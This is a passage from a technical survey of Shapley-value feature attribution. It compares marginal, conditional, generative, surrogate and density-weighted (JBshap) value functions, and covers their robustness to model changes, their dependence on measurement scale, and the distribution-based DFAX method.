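| Weighted records and Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best estimator depends on the data. The Gaussian model generally did best on Gaussian features, and weighted records did best when the data formed two separate clusters. In a test with three Gaussian features and a linear model, every conditional estimator beat marginal removal once the pairwise correlation exceeded 0.05.

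TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, was meant to capture some of the dependence between features by following the tree's branches. Here it did no better than marginal removal, and other tests found that its scores roughly track the marginal ones. Yet *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still equates TreeSHAP's path-dependent setting with the observational estimate, another name for conditional removal.

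The choice of estimator can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied the combined method to a mortgage-default model with 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions, and summed the scores within groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. The true scores are unknown, so the example shows only that the two methods can disagree widely. Categorical features are harder for the Gaussian and copula methods. *groupShapley* (2021) cites two later extensions. One uses vine copulas, which build up the dependence from pairs of features, and the other uses conditional inference trees for data with both numerical and categorical features.

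### Generating the missing part

Neither matching nor Gaussian formulas will get far with photographs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, train a neural network to generate the missing part instead. They start from a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. An encoder $q(z\mid x)$ compresses an input into a short code $z$, and a decoder $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ turns a code back into an input. To these they add a masked encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$, which sees only the known features and learns to produce the codes that the full encoder would have produced. Training maximises

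$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\bigr),$$

where KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the middle one pulls the two encoders together, and the last keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve $p_0$. To estimate $v(S)$, the explainer draws codes from the masked encoder, decodes them, and averages the model's outputs on the results. The generator depends only on the data, so the same one can serve every model trained on them.

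This training doesn't force the decoder to reproduce the known features exactly. Yeh and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that the samples changed parts of the image that should have stayed fixed, such as the colour of a truck's cab or a dog's right ear. The average then includes images that don't match the known features. Copying the known pixels back over the sample fixes this, but the generated part was made to fit different pixels and may no longer match its surroundings.

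Other researchers have used generators with other explainers. Frye and colleagues cite 2019 work by Chang and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues on explaining image classifiers in ways that respect the data distribution. Taufiq and colleagues cite a version of LIME by Saito and colleagues that draws its samples from a generative adversarial network, a generator trained to produce samples that a second network classifies as real.

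A good generator can make an important feature look unimportant. Given a dog's body with the head missing, it will usually fill in a dog's head. The classifier still predicts "dog", so a method that hides one region at a time gives the head a score near zero. The same thing happened to both home-ownership columns under occlusion with conditional removal. Shapley values are less affected because they also measure what the head adds when most of the body is hidden.

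For text, a language model that predicts words from their context can fill in the hidden ones. If we hide "not" in "The film was not good", the model might predict "very", "really" and "not", each with a probability. Averaging the classifier's outputs over these predictions, weighted by their probabilities, estimates $v(S)$. But the language model's training text may differ from the reviews used to train the classifier, so a filled-in sentence can be good English and still be unlike the classifier's training data.

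### Predicting the average directly

Frye and colleagues' other method skips the filling in. They train a second network $g(x_S)$, the surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. (This $g$ is unrelated to the second home-ownership model.) The missing features receive a code value, such as −1, that never occurs in the data, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2,$$

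with subsets $S$ drawn at the frequencies in the Shapley formula. This works because the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean. For the home-ownership model $f=x_1$, a surrogate that sees only $x_2=1$ meets the target 1 in 98% of cases and 0 in the rest, and its best single guess is 0.98.

The surrogate has to be retrained for every new model, but it needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. Frye and colleagues compared the methods by how well each value function predicts $f(x)$ on held-out data. The error can't reach zero, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction.

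| Data | Marginal removal | Masked autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (10 yes-or-no answers) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (8 measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income (13 features) | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate has the lowest error on every dataset, perhaps unsurprisingly, since its training minimises exactly this error. It also comes very close to the optimum on the drug data, the only dataset where the optimum is known. But the drug data has only ten yes-or-no answers per person, and many people share the same combination, so this is also the dataset where simply matching records works.

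Yeh and colleagues proved that a surrogate can do no better than matching records if it is flexible enough to fit its training set perfectly. With $m$ training records, the loss for a fixed subset $S$ and fixed known values $x_S$ involves only the records that share those values. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{i:\,x^i_S=x_S}\bigl(f(x^i)-g(x_S)\bigr)=0,$$

so the best $g(x_S)$ is the average of $f$ over the matching records. This is the empirical average again, with all its faults. For a training record whose values are all unique, the perfect surrogate returns $f(x)$ as soon as it knows any one feature, and every feature gets the same score. For a new input that matches no record, the training loss doesn't determine the answer at all. It depends on how the network fills in between the points it has seen.

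Regularisation is anything that stops a network from fitting each record separately, such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. A regularised surrogate has to give similar outputs for similar known values, so in effect it pools nearby records. Yeh and colleagues accept that strong regularisation can prevent the collapse, but they object that the surrogate learns the model's outputs only at the training records, while the true conditional average also depends on the model's outputs at all the other realistic inputs.

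How far real surrogates collapse is less clear. In the example with the irrelevant third feature, the surrogate still gave that feature more credit than the other two, even with 100,000 records. However, that surrogate was a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar records, so it was bound to behave like matching. Frye and colleagues chose their networks' size and learning rate by the error on held-out data, which penalises memorising. A surrogate that Yeh and colleagues trained on census data had an error of 0.0136 on its training records and 0.0278 on new ones, which suggests some memorising but not a full collapse.

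A low held-out error doesn't guarantee correct scores. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned their census surrogate to hide the influence of sex. The score for sex fell by more than half, while the held-out error went from 0.0278 to 0.0277. Anyone who relies on a surrogate therefore has to trust whoever trained it. Even an exact conditional average fails strong T-robustness, because a rare known value can put every query in a region of low density.

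### What realistic filling-in reveals

Frye and colleagues' experiments provide the best case for accepting these difficulties. In one, they trained a network on the records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex was switched. The new model was just as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The overall importance of sex dropped to zero under marginal removal, but the two models got similar explanations under conditional removal. An auditor with only the marginal scores could have concluded that the further training had removed a bias, even though hardly any predictions had changed.

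Their outlier experiment involves no manipulation. Each simulated record had 20 readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1, plus a little noise. In 1% of the records, the first five readings pointed to the opposite value, and a standard outlier detector learned to identify these records with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the highest scores. Marginal removal failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was very low and for two-thirds when it was higher. Conditional removal made far fewer errors, although it had the advantage of using the exact distribution. Marginal removal made errors because it can splice a record near 0 with one near 1, which breaks the agreement between readings and creates new outliers.

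Frye and colleagues also show what conditional scores mean when a model's output $f(x)$ equals the true probability of the outcome $y$ given $x$. Averaging $f(x)$ over the missing features then gives $v(S)=p(y\mid x_S)$, the best possible prediction from the known features. A feature's score therefore measures how much it helps to predict the outcome, regardless of which features the model uses. To check this, they trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict from ten other drugs whether someone had used LSD. They then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores.

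Averaging the scores over a dataset gives each feature's share of the model's accuracy, but this interpretation can fail with marginal removal. On the abalone data, where four weights and three lengths are tightly correlated, one measurement received a large negative share, which would suggest that the model is more accurate without it. With conditional removal, all the shares were positive. For handwritten digits, conditional removal produced maps in which the pen strokes stand out. This is weaker evidence than the outlier test, because a map that looks sensible to a person may not describe the model correctly.

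### The model's dependence or the information in the data

Janzing and colleagues would still object, because they want an attribution to describe what the program does with its inputs. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and they cite Aas and colleagues as an example. In their view, the 0.24 for the unused ownership column is an error, and estimating it more accurately doesn't help.

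Both groups ran experiments and got the results they expected. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$ as the correct score. Marginal removal came much closer to this score than conditional removal did, on simulated data and on features from smartphone sensors. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as correct and found marginal removal about six times less accurate than their best estimator. These results don't conflict, and they can't settle the dispute, because each group measured error against its own definition of the correct score.

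A better argument against conditional removal looks at what happens to rankings. Taufiq and colleagues let a model equal its first feature, $f=x_1$, and gave it an unused second feature with a correlation of 0.85. Conditional removal ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of inputs. One can check this by hand. With both features following a standard bell curve, $v(\{2\})=0.85x_2$, so

$$\phi_1=x_1-0.425\,x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.425\,x_2.$$

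The unused feature has the larger absolute score whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.85x_2$, which happens with probability $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi$, or about 32%. This isn't caused by estimation error, so more data won't help.

The same researchers tested conditional removal on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs, but on unrealistic ones it used two invented columns that they had made correlated with race. The conditional scores ranked an invented column first more often than race, which counts against the claim that conditional removal exposes hidden bias. Some of the failure may come from the surrogate they used to estimate the scores, since exact conditional scores weren't available for comparison.

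Defenders of conditional removal can reply that the invented columns carry information about race, and that an auditor looking for stand-ins would want to know about them. Chen and colleagues give a cleaner example from a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. Conditional removal still gave body mass index a score, because it is correlated with features the model uses. It can likewise reveal that a model relies indirectly on a protected attribute its designers removed. But adding body mass index to the explanation shrank the other features' scores, so the explanation depends on which features someone chooses to include. Chen and colleagues also note that there are simpler ways to find stand-ins, such as checking the correlations directly.

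They argue that whether an attribution should be true to the model or to the data depends on its purpose, and they tested a case of each.

For the model, the experiment used LendingClub loans and a logistic regression that predicted default. It ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Someone who takes a better-paid job may change several at once, and neither kind of removal accounts for that. To address this, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third value function, which uses known causal relations among the features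 and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features.

Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit across each group. This is useful to a researcher choosing genes for the next experiment, who doesn't care which ones a particular model picked.

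The researchers then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and used marginal scores. This worked about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas computing the matrices for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So someone who wants to learn about the data may do better to change the model than the explainer. An auditor can't do this, because they have to explain the model that a company uses.

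Choosing by purpose doesn't solve the robustness problem. Chen and colleagues tested only linear models, so they didn't encounter the accidents of training that can affect a neural network's marginal scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors. For example, we could replace the two home-ownership columns with $a=x_1$, the first source's answer, and $b$, which is 1 if the two sources disagree. The sources disagree for 2% of applicants whatever the value of $a$, so $a$ and $b$ are independent. For the applicant with $a=1$ and $b=0$, the scores are $(0.5,0)$ for the model $f$ and $(0.49,0.01)$ for the model $g$ under both kinds of removal. Each factor's score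 differs by only 0.01 between the models, and $b$, which $f$ does not use, scores 0 for $f$. Such factors are easy to find for two columns but hard to find for hundreds of correlated features, and the resulting scores would no longer refer to the columns in the lender's file.

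## Weighting the model by data density

Conditional removal is meant to avoid unrealistic inputs by choosing better replacement values. Yeh and colleagues keep the simple replacement values and multiply the model's output at each query point by the data density there. A record that almost never occurs therefore contributes almost nothing to the scores, whatever the model returns for it. The rule takes little computation and meets their robustness condition exactly. However, its scores reflect both the model and the data, and recording a feature on a different scale can change them.

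### What strong T-robustness requires

Strong T-robustness requires that if $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\epsilon$ at every $x$, then $v(S)$ differs between the two models by at most $T\epsilon$ for every $S$. The same $T$ must work for all models, densities and explained inputs. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the models can differ by up to 1 where the density is 0.01, and by any amount where it is zero.

A Shapley score changes by at most twice the largest change in $v$, so the condition also limits the change in each score to $2T\epsilon$.

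The home-ownership models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ meet the premise with $\epsilon=0.01$. The table shows how much $v(\{1\})$ changes for the applicant $(1,1)$ when $g$ replaces $f$. The last row uses Yeh and colleagues' rule, which multiplies the model's output at the baseline query by the query's probability.

| Removal rule | Gap in $v(\{1\})$ | Gap divided by $\epsilon$ | Finite $T$ for all distributions? |
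|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 1 | 100 | no |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 50 | no |
| Conditional | 0.02 | 2 | no |
| Joint baseline | 0.01 | 1 | yes, $T=1$ |

For this distribution, $T=100$ would be enough for every rule, because no record has probability below 0.01. But if each mixed record instead has probability $q$, then $\epsilon=q$, while the baseline gap remains 1 and the marginal gap 0.5. For small enough $q$, the ratios $1/q$ and $1/(2q)$ exceed any fixed $T$.

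Conditional removal survives this test, since its gap is $2q$ and the ratio stays at 2. To see where it fails, write it as

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{p(x_S)}\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

The premise limits the change in the product under the integral, but dividing by $p(x_S)$ magnifies that change when the known values are rare. Yeh and colleagues prove the failure with $f_1=x_1$ and two independent standard normal features. Suppose the explained input is $(0,4)$ and the second model adds 1 to the output wherever $x_2=4$ (a very thin strip around that line also works). The density on the line is at most 0.000053, so $\epsilon$ takes that value. With $S=\{2\}$, conditional removal holds $x_2$ at 4 in every query, so $v(\{2\})$ rises from 0 to 1. This change is about 19,000 times $\epsilon$, and the ratio grows without limit as the explained input moves further out. Under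 baseline removal with reference $(0,0)$, $v(\{2\})$ is the model's output at $(0,4)$, so it also rises by 1.

A shorter argument shows that all three ordinary rules fail strong T-robustness. They set $v([d])=f(x)$ so that the scores account for the whole prediction. For an applicant with the record $(1,0)$, $f$ returns 1 and $g$ returns 0, so replacing $f$ with $g$ changes $v([d])$ by $100\epsilon$. It's hard to see this as a defect, because the two models treat that applicant differently, but strong T-robustness forbids it. A rule can pass only if it stops accounting for $f(x)$ at rare inputs or gives no explanation for them.

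### Multiplying by the density

Yeh and colleagues call their rule the joint baseline value function:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

The Shapley values computed from it are joint baseline Shapley values, or JBshap. The robustness proof takes one line. At any query point $z$,

$$|f_1(z)p(z)-f_2(z)p(z)|=|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|\,p(z)\le\epsilon,$$

so $T=1$ and no score moves by more than $2\epsilon$.

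For $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$, with reference $(0,0)$, the values are $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1\})=0.01$, $v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=0.49$. The scores are $(0.25,0.24)$ for $f$ and $(0.24,0.25)$ for $g$. Each pair adds up to $f(x)p(x)-f(b)p(b)=0.49$ instead of a difference between two predictions. JBshap satisfies strong implementation invariance, because the product of the model and the density is zero wherever the density is zero. It does not satisfy efficiency in the usual sense or the dummy property for models, the other two of the three properties that cannot all hold.

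The guarantee limits the absolute change in a score, which can be large compared with the score. The applicant $(1,0)$ has scores of $(0.01,0)$ under $f$ and $(0,0)$ under $g$. The change is within the bound of 0.02, yet it reduces the only nonzero score to zero. Scores for rare inputs are small, so the guarantee gives them little protection.

A randomised version, RJBshap, replaces the fixed reference with values drawn from a chosen distribution $p_b$:

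$$v(S)=\int f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p_b(x'_{\bar S})\,dx'_{\bar S}.$$

Averaging cannot increase the largest change, so $T=1$ here too. If $p_b$ is uniform, it equals some constant $C_0$, and the integral is $C_0\,p(x_S)$ times the conditional value function. RJBshap is robust because it does not divide by $p(x_S)$. But that division makes conditional removal an average prediction, on the same scale as the model's outputs. When $f(x)$ is the true probability of an outcome $y$ given $x$, conditional removal returns the probability of $y$ given the known features, whereas JBshap returns the joint density of $y$ and the query point.

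### How the axioms lead to the product

Yeh and colleagues prove that the product of the model and the density is the only value function that satisfies seven axioms. Most of the axioms resemble the Shapley properties, but they apply to $v$ and treat the model and the density together.

| Axiom | What it requires | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Set relevance | $v(S)$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at inputs that share the known values $x_S$ | removes all other inputs |
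| Dummy player | Adding a feature that both $f$ and $p$ ignore leaves $v(S)$ unchanged | reduces $v(S)$ to the case of no known features |
| Null player | $v(\emptyset)$ depends only on $f(b)$ and $p(b)$ | leaves two numbers |
| Linearity | $v$ is linear in $f$ and in $p$ | makes $v$ a multiple of their product |
| Efficiency | $v([d])-v(\emptyset)=f(x)p(x)-f(b)p(b)$ | sets the multiple to 1 |
| Symmetry | Features that $f$, $p$, $x$ and $b$ treat alike have the same effect on $v$ | none |
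| Strong T-robustness | Small density-weighted changes in $f$ cause small changes in $v$ | none |

The proof has four steps.

1. Build new functions $f'$ and $p'$ that overwrite the features in $S$ with the values $x_S$ before evaluating $f$ and $p$. They match the originals on every input that shares those values, so by set relevance $v(S)$ is the same for both pairs.
2. The new functions ignore the features in $S$. By the dummy axiom, those features can leave the set one at a time, and so $v(S)=v(\emptyset)$ for the new pair.
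3. By the null player axiom, $v(\emptyset)$ depends only on $f'(b)$ and $p'(b)$, which are $f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$ and $p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$.
4. By linearity, doubling either number doubles $v$. Only a constant times their product behaves this way, and efficiency makes the constant 1.

Yeh and colleagues note that the proof never uses the robustness axiom, so this axiom doesn't single out the formula. The other axioms nearly presuppose the formula. The null player axiom immediately excludes marginal and conditional removal, since both start from an average prediction instead of the prediction at one reference input. The efficiency axiom already contains the product $f\cdot p$.

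Linearity in $p$ is the hardest axiom to justify. Suppose a lender merges the files of two equally large towns. The average prediction for homeowners in the merged file gives more weight to the town with more homeowners, as it should. Linearity would weight the two towns' values equally, so conditional removal violates the axiom for a good reason.

The axiom also comes in two versions. The main text of the paper allows any non-negative weights, while an appendix requires them to add up to 1, as they do when one mixes two populations. The proof needs the version without that restriction, because a doubled density no longer integrates to 1. (The overwritten $p'$ in step 1 may not be a proper density either.) If only mixtures count, step 4 gives

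$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,\bigl(C\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S})+D\bigr)$$

for some constants $C$ and $D$. Ordinary baseline removal is the case $C=0$, $D=1$. It then takes efficiency or strong T-robustness to force $D=0$. So robustness does help to determine the formula under the more natural version of linearity, although the published proof doesn't use it this way.

### Estimating the density with a classifier

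The explainer needs $p$ only at its query points. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by noise-contrastive estimation, a method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen described in 2010. They train a classifier $h$ on equal numbers of real records and noise records, with a target of 1 for real and 0 for noise. To make a noise record, they take a real one and replace a random set of features with the baseline, which gives the same kind of input that the explainer will later query. If the noise has density $q$, the ideal classifier outputs

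$$h(z)=\frac{p(z)}{p(z)+q(z)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(z)=q(z)\,\frac{h(z)}{1-h(z)}.$$

Yeh and colleagues treat $q$ as constant over the query points, so the odds $h/(1-h)$ give the density up to a common factor. A query point with an output of 0.8 has odds of 4 and one with an output of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, so the first gets 16 times the weight of the second. The common factor rescales the scores without changing their ranking.

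If every record has unique values, the noise is close to constant except at the fully masked input, which any record can produce. It is not constant when values repeat. For the two ownership columns, masking with reference $(0,0)$ produces $(0,0)$ about 62% of the time and $(1,1)$ about 12% of the time. The ideal odds are therefore 0.79 for $(0,0)$ and 4 for $(1,1)$, although both records have probability 0.49. The estimate still gives the mixed records little weight, with odds of 0.08, but it weights two equally common records very differently.

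For numerical stability, the researchers also clip the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99. The odds then range from 1/99 to 99, so no query's weight reaches zero. The small weight left on rare inputs hardly matters for a model that returns probabilities, but if the outputs are unbounded, a large enough change at a very rare input can still move the scores. Clipping matters more if real photographs occupy a thin surface, because an ideal classifier would separate them perfectly from masked copies and the clipping limits would determine the weights.

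Sarpong and Commey point out that realistic filling-in requires an additional model that someone must validate. Weighting by data density also requires such a model, although it is a simple classifier instead of a generator.

### Tests on income records and photographs

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on census data with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They made the network depend on sex, then compared it with an altered version that made the same prediction for over 99% of test points. Where the two networks disagreed, their predicted probabilities differed by only 0.07 on average. They averaged the scores over 100 test points, scaled them so that their absolute values added to 1, and repeated the experiment five times with different data splits.

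Under baseline and marginal removal, the score for sex went from positive to negative. Under conditional removal it fell by more than half, whether the average was estimated by sampling or with the fine-tuned surrogate. With JBshap and RJBshap it fell only slightly, and for JBshap the standard deviation over the five runs was below 0.01 for every feature. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem covers raw scores and the experiment used rescaled ones. The test doesn't show what would happen if someone searched for inputs where the density estimate is wrong.

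For photographs, they used the first 50 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a network with 80% accuracy. They blanked out the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the output fell, averaged over 50 images. A smaller area under the resulting curve counts as better.

| Removal rule | Area for $f\cdot p$ | Area for $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
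| Baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional, with a surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

JBshap does best when the test measures the model's output multiplied by the data density, while ordinary baseline removal does best when the test measures the model's output alone. Yeh and colleagues suggest that JBshap highlights pixels that affect both the prediction and the density. In one picture, it picks out an alligator's head, while the other two methods mark the whole animal. The picture doesn't show which method better explains the classifier, and deletion tests have the further problem of running the model on unrealistic images.

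Training the density classifier took 74 seconds, against 2,976 seconds for the surrogate. Computing the scores for a single image took about 1,800 seconds with any of the three rules, so the training time saved is less than the time needed to score two images. The saving would be larger for the full collection of 1,000 classes.

As a shortcut for computing the image scores, the researchers also set $v(S)=0$ whenever fewer than 80% of the pixels are known, because heavily masked images have very low density. They reveal the pixels in ten random orders per image, and a pixel gets credit only in the orders where it falls in the last fifth, which is two of the ten on average. The scores therefore compare the photograph with copies that are at most one-fifth blank, which keeps the queries fairly realistic but makes each score a noisy estimate.

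### Scores for the product instead of the model

Taufiq and colleagues object that JBshap and RJBshap explain the function $f(x)p(x)$, which can depend on different features from $f$. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density gives

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

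The feature that the model uses, $x_1$, has cancelled out, leaving only the unused $x_2$. RJBshap therefore gives $x_1$ a score of zero at every input. When Taufiq and colleagues computed the scores for 500 points, RJBshap always ranked $x_2$ first and marginal removal always ranked $x_1$ first.

The comparison has a technical flaw. The average of $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ over a standard normal feature is infinite, so exact marginal scores don't exist for this model, and the scores in the experiment depend on the sample. The objection still holds if we compare JBshap with baseline removal instead. At $(2,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$, baseline removal gives $(6.39,0)$ and JBshap gives $(0,-0.063)$.

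The same problem arises with ordinary models, not just with a contrived one that exactly cancels the density. For example, if a model returns 1 for everybody, JBshap still gives the first ownership column a score of −0.48 for the applicant $(1,0)$, because changing that column from 0 to 1 turns a common record into a rare one. The model ignores every feature, so this score reflects only the data.

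The size of a JBshap score also depends on which class is explained. Suppose $f=x_1$ is the probability that a lender approves a loan, so $1-f$ is the probability of rejection. Under ordinary baseline removal, the first column's score for the applicant $(1,0)$ is 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. With JBshap the two scores are 0.01 and −0.49, so owning a home would appear to barely matter if approval is explained, but to matter a great deal if rejection is.

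Outliers cause a related problem. Yeh and colleagues return to the model $10x_1-10x_2$ at the input $(3,-3,10)$, where conditional estimates from matching records wrongly assign importance to the irrelevant third feature. They report that JBshap gives this feature low importance with as few as ten records, but they count any negative score as ideal. With the true density, JBshap's scores are about $(0.0036,\,0.0036,\,-0.0072)$, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. This happens because the input has almost no density, which makes $v([d])$ nearly zero, and JBshap attributes this to the unusual third value.

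Taufiq and colleagues found similar errors in less extreme settings. In their test with a correlation of 0.85, RJBshap ranked the unused feature first for about 20% of inputs, less often than conditional removal did. On the criminal-defendant data, RJBshap, like conditional removal, ranked an invented column first more often than race. They attribute this to the density, which depends on those columns in much the same way as on race.

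Better density estimates don't solve the problem. In another of their experiments, with 50 highly correlated features, the model used only the first feature on 99.9% of the data. RJBshap ranked that feature first for 10.0% to 17.5% of inputs, depending on how long they trained the density estimator. With the exact density, it ranked the feature first for 13.1% of inputs, a lower share than with the crudest estimate.

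Yeh and colleagues accept that a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score. They argue that the dummy property should apply only when neither the model nor the density depends on a feature, because they want explanations to take both into account. This aim is coherent, and the scores show which features make an input both plausible and likely to get a high output. But an auditor who wants to know how a lender's model uses race needs the model's contribution alone, and can't separate it from the density's. Running JBshap on the constant model as well would at least show how large the density's contribution can be.

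Taufiq and colleagues also criticise the robustness condition because it still restricts how much a model can change outside the region of interest. If the change there exceeds $\epsilon/p(x)$, the guarantee no longer applies, and JBshap fails their subspace T-robustness for every finite $T$.

### Dependence on units and scales

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how people record the features. Multiplying a feature by a constant $c$ divides the density by $|c|$ everywhere. Every $v(S)$ and every JBshap score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The tolerance $\epsilon$ also changes by that factor, so $T$ is still 1.

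Curved transformations are more serious. If $u_i=t_i(x_i)$ replaces each feature $x_i$, and the model is adjusted to give everyone the same prediction as before, the new density at a point is the old one divided by the product of the slopes $|t_i'|$ there. The new value function is then

$$v_{\text{new}}(S)=K\,v(S)\prod_{i\in S}\frac{|t_i'(b_i)|}{|t_i'(x_i)|},$$

where $K$ is the same for every $S$. For a straight-line rescaling, every ratio in the product is 1. For a logarithm, the ratio is $x_i/b_i$, so different sets of known features get different weights.

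This can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $20,000 and $120,000, and a model that uses only income predicts a default probability of 0.3 at $50,000 and 0.2 at $100,000. The reference income is $50,000 and the applicant earns $100,000.

| Income recorded in | Density at $50,000 | Density at $100,000 | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
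| Dollars | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 | −0.000001 |
| Natural log of dollars | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |

When income is measured in dollars, it lowers the applicant's predicted risk. When it is measured in log dollars, it appears to raise the risk, even though the model makes the same prediction for every applicant in both cases. Baseline, marginal and conditional removal are not affected, because they average the model's outputs, and these averages don't depend on how the inputs are expressed.

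Percentiles are another common choice. If the features are independent and continuous, converting each one to its percentile (as a fraction from 0 to 1) makes the density 1 everywhere. JBshap then becomes ordinary baseline Shapley. The theorem still gives $T=1$, but it now applies only if the models differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every input, however unusual. So the scale determines which differences between models the theorem permits.

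This is an instance of a general result about densities. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible change of representation can make a density uniform or reverse which points have high and low density. Changing a single dimension can be enough to mislead a density-based detector. They conclude that even a perfect density estimate cannot identify unusual inputs without further assumptions. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) assumes that unusual inputs follow a uniform distribution, in which case no detector beats one that ranks inputs by the density of ordinary data. This assumption also depends on the representation, because a distribution that is uniform in dollars is not uniform in log dollars.

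High density can also occur where there are hardly any data. Le Lan and Dinh note that a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions is densest at the centre, but most of its mass lies at a distance of about $\sqrt D$ from the centre. With 100 independent features, the density at the centre is about $5\times10^{21}$ times the density at a typical point. If the baseline is the average of each feature, JBshap gives by far the most weight to the all-average record, which resembles no real person. For photographs, by contrast, a completely blank image gets almost no weight.

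The classifier estimate avoids part of the problem because its odds are a ratio of two densities, $p/q$, and changing the scale divides both by the same factor. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) makes this point about likelihood ratios in general, but warns that the choice of background noise often brings the dependence back. For example, masking the same records with the same reference values would give the same ideal odds in dollars and in log dollars, but generating new noise uniformly on each scale would not. The odds also equal the density only if $q$ is constant, so scores weighted by the odds depend less on units but lose the exact guarantee of $T=1$.

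None of this affects purely categorical data, where $p$ is a probability and relabelling the categories doesn't change it.

### Scores from densities alone

A later method uses densities without querying the model on altered inputs at all. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out synthetic records. Their method, DFAX, starts with a set of real records and the class that the model predicts for each. To score a feature, it estimates how common the explained input's value is among records in the predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others:

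$$\phi_i=p_i(x_i\mid\text{same predicted class})-p_i(x_i\mid\text{other classes}).$$

Changing the model's predictions for inputs other than these records cannot change the scores. The method also needs no access to the model once the predictions are saved, which helps when queries are expensive or the model is private.

DFAX gives even more credit to an unused near-copy than conditional removal does. For the ownership model $f=x_1$ at $(1,1)$, with simple frequencies as density estimates, DFAX gives the first column a score of $1-0=1$ and the second a score of $0.98-0.02=0.96$. Li and Ting want to describe the model's behaviour on its operating data, and on those data the columns are almost interchangeable.

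DFAX also misses the effects of combinations because it looks at one feature at a time. Suppose two independent binary features are each 1 half the time, and a model returns 1 exactly when they differ. Each value is equally common in both predicted classes, so both features score zero, although together they determine every prediction. For continuous features, the scores again depend on the units, since each score is a difference between densities on that feature's scale. Li and Ting standardise all features in their experiments, which makes the scores comparable by convention.

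## Restricting model queries to a high-density region

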